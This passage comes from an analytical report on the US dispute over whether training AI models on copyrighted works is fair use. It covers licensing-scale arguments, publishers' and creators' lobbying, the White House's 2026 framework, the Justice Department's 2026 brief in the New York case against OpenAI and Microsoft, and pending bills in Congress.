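Supporters of fair use reply more convincingly that nobody could negotiate that many licences. Sag notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. He calculates that the New York Times would need about 158,500 years to publish that much, at a generous estimate of 1.82 million tokens a week. He calls licensing on that scale "a fantasy" as a basis for industrial policy, though he thinks deals for premium material have a useful role.

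His calculation shows that no single publisher could supply enough data to train a model, but a developer might still combine licences from large publishers with free material, or pay into a collective scheme. Licensing would be hardest for ordinary websites, whose owners are mostly not the ones suing. Small companies, unlike Microsoft, could afford neither large fees nor the staff to negotiate them, so a licensing requirement might well protect the biggest developers from American competitors.

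Fair use does not guarantee access either. Authors Alliance warned that publishers can forbid text mining in their licences and terms of service, even where copyright law would allow it. If American developers won every copyright case, they would still have less than the "unfettered access" that OpenAI says their Chinese rivals have.

If copyrighted works make little difference to a model's performance, losing them could not decide a race with China. OpenAI's submission gives a rule of thumb that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources produces roughly the same improvement. If that held for data alone, a developer that lost half its data would lose about 30 percent of what it would gain from having ten times as much, which would be a setback but not a fatal one. OpenAI also said it had found a way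 to improve models by using more computing power when they answer questions, which makes training data less decisive than it once was.

Any one copyright owner's share of the training data is tiny. If the Times's six million articles average 1,000 words each, they come to about 8 billion tokens, or 0.05 percent of what Meta used for Llama 3. Sag's comparison can therefore support either side, since it suggests both that licensing is hopeless and that AI companies could do without any one newspaper.

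Even if each owner's share of the training data is small, the shares add up. Copyright covers almost everything that people write online, registered or not, so requiring permission for all of it would remove most of the training data at once. The amount of text is also a poor measure of its value. Developers pay for news archives, presumably because edited prose and reliable facts are worth more to them than the same amount of random web text. Microsoft and GitHub argued that models trained on too narrow a range of sources may become biased or inaccurate.

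In 2025 researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and several universities trained two small language models entirely on public-domain and openly licensed text. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had been trained with similar amounts of computing power. This shows that a developer can build a competent model without relying on fair use. But Meta had released those Llama models in 2023, and the researchers did not test whether the approach would work for the largest and most capable systems, which were OpenAI's concern.

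### Moving training to other countries

Sag's comparison of national laws gives a more persuasive reason for concern than OpenAI's argument does. In his account, the US and Israel permit much AI training through fair use, while Japan, Singapore and the EU have specific exceptions in their laws. The details vary, but all of them sometimes let developers copy works for computer analysis without permission. A broad ruling against fair use would make the US stricter than its allies. Sag includes the EU among the places that would then have an advantage, even though it lets rightsholders opt out.

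He expects American companies would respond by training their models in Singapore, Israel or Japan. They could then serve American customers from abroad or bring the finished models back to the United States. He thinks this would work because the law requires permission or an exception for the copies made during training, but a finished model is generally not a copy of anything.

A court might reject that legal point and decide that a model which can reproduce passages of a work, as ChatGPT's models did for the publishers' experts, does contain a copy of it. Moving would also be expensive, because Microsoft was spending more than half of its $80 billion on data centres in the United States, which it cannot move to Singapore.

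If Sag is right, though, OpenAI's conclusion is wrong, because American companies would keep their access to data by training in friendly countries. The US would lose some investment and jobs to Japan or Singapore, but it would not lose the AI race to China. Authors would gain little, since the copying would continue in places where they could not sue over it under American law.

A defeat in court need not be permanent either. Sag urged the government to be ready with legislation that would restore fair use for training or create a specific exemption. Congress can be slow, and rights holders would fight such a bill, so developers might face several years of uncertainty.

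## Publishers' and creators' reaction and the government's response

Rights holders took part in the same White House consultation as OpenAI and Google. Several large groups sent their comments on 14 March 2025, the day after the two companies sent theirs.

### Hollywood's open letter

More than 400 actors, directors, musicians and executives signed an open letter and sent it to OSTP before the deadline of midnight on 15 March, according to TheWrap's *Ben Stiller, Aubrey Plaza Among More Than 400 Stars Who Urge Trump*. CBS News' *Hundreds of actors and Hollywood insiders sign open letter* soon put the number above 420 and named the actress Natasha Lyonne as the group's leader. Paul McCartney, Cate Blanchett and Guillermo del Toro also signed.

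The signers asked the administration to uphold existing copyright law. In *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*, posted on the petition site Change.org, they accused the two companies of seeking "a special government exemption". They wrote that access to American films, writing and music was not a matter of national security, and that the companies could get it by negotiating licences like everyone else.

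The accusation was partly unfair to OpenAI, which had asked the government to preserve fair use as OpenAI understood it. That request amounts to an exemption only if training is otherwise illegal, and the courts hadn't settled whether it is. The accusation fits Google a little better, since Google had also praised text and data mining exceptions, which US law does not have.

Some of the signers had a business interest in licensing. Lyonne listed the AI film studio Asteria among her affiliations, and several others worked for Moonvalley, which sells a video model trained on licensed footage. Requiring AI companies to buy licences would raise costs for Moonvalley's competitors but not for Moonvalley.

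### The licensing market

Publishers made a more detailed case, based on the claim that a market for training data already works. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,200 American publishers, told OSTP that the press had reported over 100 major licensing deals, with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the buyers. The Association of American Publishers warned that a "bloated fair use defense" would destroy this market while it was still developing. The Copyright Alliance (2025), a lobby group for copyright owners, explained in a footnote to its comments that this could happen because developers who expect the law to change in their favour have a reason to wait instead of signing deals.

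To show what was at stake for writers, the Authors Guild cited its latest survey, in which full-time authors earned a median of just over $20,000 from writing in 2022. The Guild wanted Congress to exempt authors from antitrust law so they could license their books collectively, as songwriters do. Ten music, performers' and labour groups, including the record labels' association, also filed joint comments (RIAA (2025)).

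Licensing deals matter in court as well as in politics. Judge Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross, and the News/Media Alliance cited his ruling. Each licence that OpenAI or Microsoft buys therefore gives publishers more evidence that such a market exists.

The companies mainly replied that they could not find and pay all the copyright owners. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, still agrees that this is true of most training data, but sees a market developing for a few concentrated collections, such as the discussion site Reddit.

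Both sides could be right about different material. A developer might still pay a newspaper for live or paywalled articles even if training on old ones were free. But developers presumably also pay today for protection from lawsuits, which a clear ruling for fair use would make worthless. Most of the contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much less developers would pay.

The publishers agreed with OpenAI on two points. Both disliked the EU's opt-out, though OpenAI thought it gave copyright owners too much power and the publishers thought it gave them too little. The Copyright Alliance pointed out that a song may play on a streaming service, in advertisements and behind other people's videos, so its owner cannot attach an opt-out to every copy. Both sides had also said that existing law was adequate, and each evidently expected to win in court. The Copyright Alliance quoted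 OpenAI and Google telling the Copyright Office in 2023 that the law was adequate.

The News/Media Alliance objected that AI companies were citing Chinese infringement to argue that Americans should give up their own rules. It also noted OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek had built its models from ChatGPT's outputs. CreativeFuture (2025), which campaigns for the creative industries, renewed the objection in a White House consultation that October, warning against letting AI companies "play by unamerican rules".

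### The newspapers' advertisements

In April 2025 hundreds of publishers joined an advertising campaign called "Support Responsible AI", according to the News/Media Alliance's *News Media Publishers Run Coordinated Ad Campaign Urging Washington to Protect Content*. The organisers asked members to run the advertisements from 7 to 13 April (News/Media Alliance, *Ads*, 2025). TechSpot reported that The New York Times and The Guardian took part, and the slogans included "AI Steals from You Too".

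The campaign called on Washington to make AI companies pay creators, to require them to disclose and credit their sources, and to stop monopolies from coercing publishers. Three weeks earlier, the Alliance had written in its comments to OSTP that copyright law "does not require revision" and that disputes were best left to the courts. The campaign's demands fit poorly with that position, because if the courts decide that training is fair use, only a new statute could make developers pay for it.

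### Authors and librarians who support fair use

Some groups that represent writers and readers sided with the developers. The Library Copyright Alliance's *LCA Comments on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that courts should treat copying works into AI systems as fair use and refuse to enforce licence terms that take away fair use rights.

Besides a statute on training, Authors Alliance wanted Congress to repeal a separate rule against removing bylines and copyright notices, or to shield developers from it. Each violation carries damages of $2,500 to $25,000, and OpenAI's data-cleaning scripts sometimes removed that information. Authors Alliance argued that such text is often noise that makes a model worse. Its members include many academic researchers who analyse large collections of text themselves, which helps to explain why it disagrees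 with the Authors Guild.

### From the Perlmutter dismissal to the 2026 framework

The administration first intervened against the Copyright Office. On 10 May 2025, the day after the Office released its report on AI training, the White House dismissed the Office's head, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter. She sued, and in September 2025 an appeals court let her return to work while the case continued. The case was still going on a year later, according to the Axios article *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026).

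Critics linked Perlmutter's dismissal to the report, which had not concluded that all training is fair use. The timing suggests a connection, but the White House had also dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress, two days before, so it may have wanted control of the whole Library.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, did not address the dispute over training data. The Association of American Publishers at first welcomed parts of the plan, Publishers Weekly (2025) reported. But at a summit the same day, President Trump said that an AI programme could not succeed if developers had to pay for every article and book. He compared training to a person reading, as Microsoft and GitHub had in 2023, and added that China was not paying. His remarks supported OpenAI and Google but did not change the law, and none of the three executive orders on AI that he signed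 that day dealt with copyright.

In March 2026 the White House set out its view in the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations to Congress. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, quotes the main passage. The administration believed that training "does not violate copyright laws", but it acknowledged arguments to the contrary and supported letting the courts decide. It asked Congress not to do anything that would affect the courts' decision.

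The White House suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate jointly with AI companies without risking antitrust liability, which is close to what the Authors Guild had requested. But it did not want such a law to determine when a developer needs a licence. Authors would gain little from the right to bargain together if developers could train on their books for free.

### The Justice Department's brief

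On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the New York litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, three days before the parties' motions for summary judgment. The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reproduces all 20 pages. The Department can file such a statement in any pending case without the judge's permission, and the judge may ignore it.

The Department quoted the White House's statement that training "does not violate copyright laws". It omitted the rest of the sentence, in which the White House acknowledged opposing arguments and favoured leaving the matter to the courts.

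The Department argued that the armed forces and intelligence agencies need AI to analyse information, improve weapons and recommend targets, and that foreign adversaries want the same capabilities. It therefore considered any legal rule that makes it much harder to build an American AI industry a threat to national security.

This is a milder form of OpenAI's March 2025 argument. The Department did not name China or predict that America would lose a race. Like OpenAI, it did not estimate how much a duty to buy licences would slow American developers. Its main source on the military value of AI was a 2022 article from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The passage it quoted was a warning about failing to adopt AI and had nothing to do with copyright.

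The Department said that if developers had to pay for licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them, and small developers would drop out. It said old media companies would collect most of the money because they have published the most text, and called the likely result "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies".

The worry that small developers could not afford licences is reasonable, and Authors Alliance and other supporters of fair use share it. It is a less persuasive reason to rule for Microsoft, which could afford them. A collective licence with low rates for small firms might solve much of the problem.

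In a footnote, the Department then said that it "takes no position" on whether a licensing system would be financially or logistically feasible. It thus gave up the developers' best argument, that nobody could license training data on the necessary scale, and was left with the weaker claim that licences would hold back innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect US copyright. In the same footnote, it answered the publishers' fear for their market by saying that, whatever the law on training, they can sell special access to live and paywalled material, and some already do.

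**Market dilution.** The Department spent several pages on Judge Chhabria's theory that a flood of AI-written works could count as harm to the originals, and called his reasoning "deeply flawed". Its argument has three steps:

1. A court must judge each use of a work separately, so training is one use and a chatbot's answers are another.
2. Training shows nothing to the public, so it cannot replace an article in the market.
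3. An answer can replace an article, in the sense that matters to copyright, only if it closely resembles the article's protected wording. Competing in the same genre is not enough, because nobody owns a genre.

To illustrate the danger, the Department cited the writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It said that by Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway something each time she published. Chhabria had already answered a similar comparison in *Kadrey*, where he said that teaching people to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works.

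The Department made a stronger argument when it pointed out that no court had decided a case on the dilution theory, as Chhabria had recognised, and that he had developed the theory with almost no argument from the parties. In a footnote, it dismissed the Copyright Office's support for the theory, writing that Perlmutter's understanding "does not warrant deference".

The first step is the easiest to challenge because the Department applied it inconsistently. It told the court to disregard any market harm from a model's answers when judging training, yet it credited training with the benefits of those answers, such as helping journalists edit articles and people write songs and film scripts. It is hard to see why the court should count the benefits but not the harms. Four weeks later, the Third Circuit also declined to consider training in isolation, treating Ross's copying as a step towards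 a rival product.

The brief also offers OpenAI no defence against the claims about pirated books, because the Department addressed only training, not how OpenAI acquired the works. The Department accepted that an answer that reproduces an article may not be fair use, but added that a "tiny sliver" of such answers could not justify massive liability for everything else a model produces.

### Whether OpenAI's request led to the brief

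In March 2025, OpenAI asked the government to weigh in on copyright lawsuits. The brief closely matches that request. It came eighteen months later and supported OpenAI in its own case, but that does not prove that the request led to it.

Like OpenAI, Authors Alliance had asked for this, telling OSTP that the administration should make its support for fair use clear, "possibly through intervention in these suits". By then the administration had also committed itself on the issue, first in Trump's speech and then in the framework, so it had its own reasons to file.

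The companies' lobbying reports do not show whether they lobbied the Justice Department about its brief in the New York case. Microsoft reported contact with the Department in the spring of 2025, but that was more than a year before the brief, and nothing in the report connects the contact with AI training. The lobbying law also exempts some communications with an agency about court proceedings, so a conversation about the case might never appear in an LD-2 report. The brief does cite OpenAI material, but this was a page on the company's website and a slide from the court record.

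The Department may have had another motive. Fischer and Flynn place the filing in a pattern of Trump administration support for AI firms, friendly media companies and litigants who target certain news outlets. The brief's wording gives this some support. Besides the remark about "old mainstream media", the Department praised an independent writer who had used a language model to criticise the Times's reporting on data centres.

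### Reactions to the brief

Fischer and Flynn's unnamed sources said the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. Both agencies declined to comment, and the Justice Department did not respond. If the sources are right, the Department stated the government's position on a copyright question without coordinating with the two agencies that work most closely on it. Fischer and Flynn also note that no career antitrust lawyers signed the brief, although they sign many such statements. Sag, too, thought senior officials' signatures made it look like more than a routine submission.

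Publishers criticized the brief's treatment of licensing. Vivek Shah, chief executive of the publisher Ziff Davis, which is suing OpenAI, called the argument muddled because the Department complained about the burden of licensing while taking no view on whether it was feasible. The two positions are compatible, since licensing can be feasible and still expensive. But the brief leaves open whether developers could realistically have paid, which a judge may want to know.

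Albanese (2026), writing for the book trade in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, called the intervention "highly unusual" and said it could affect other cases. Book publishers had recently sued Meta and Google, and market dilution is central to both suits. Google could therefore benefit from the Department's argument even though it is not a defendant in New York.

Sag agreed with most of the brief and called it a huge victory for OpenAI. He wished the Department had explained that collective licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does in music, but not for billions, a question on which the Department took no position.

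Other groups also filed briefs in the case. The Copyright Alliance (2026) filed in support of the rights holders on 29 October. The next day, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued for fair use. Its lawyers McSherry and Noble (2026) warned in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* that a narrower rule would also hurt researchers, journalists and people with disabilities, none of whom are parties to the case.

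### Bills in Congress

Congress has been more sympathetic to rights holders than the White House has, but it has not acted. On 16 July 2025, a week before the AI Action Plan, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a Judiciary subcommittee hearing titled "Too Big to Prosecute?". Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer, told the senators that AI companies were carrying out the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in the nation's history. The novelist David Baldacci said it felt like theft when he learned that an AI system could produce storylines like his own. Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, discussed the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings (Lee, 2025). The Justice Department later cited one of his articles to argue against market dilution.

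The TRAIN Act, one of two bipartisan bills from that month that would help rights holders, would let copyright owners see a developer's training records to find out whether it had used their work. This would make suing easier for people who now cannot tell if they have a claim, though the bill would not decide whether the use was fair. Four senators, including Hawley and the Democrat Peter Welch, introduced it, and two House members did the same in January 2026. The Authors Guild and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA support it.

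Hawley's bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, is a much greater threat to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. It would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without express consent. In practice, companies would have to ask permission first instead of relying on fair use. The White House later told Congress not to make this change.

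Neither bill had become law by late November 2026, when Giella described copyright as an unclear area of AI policy that the next Congress might take up. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
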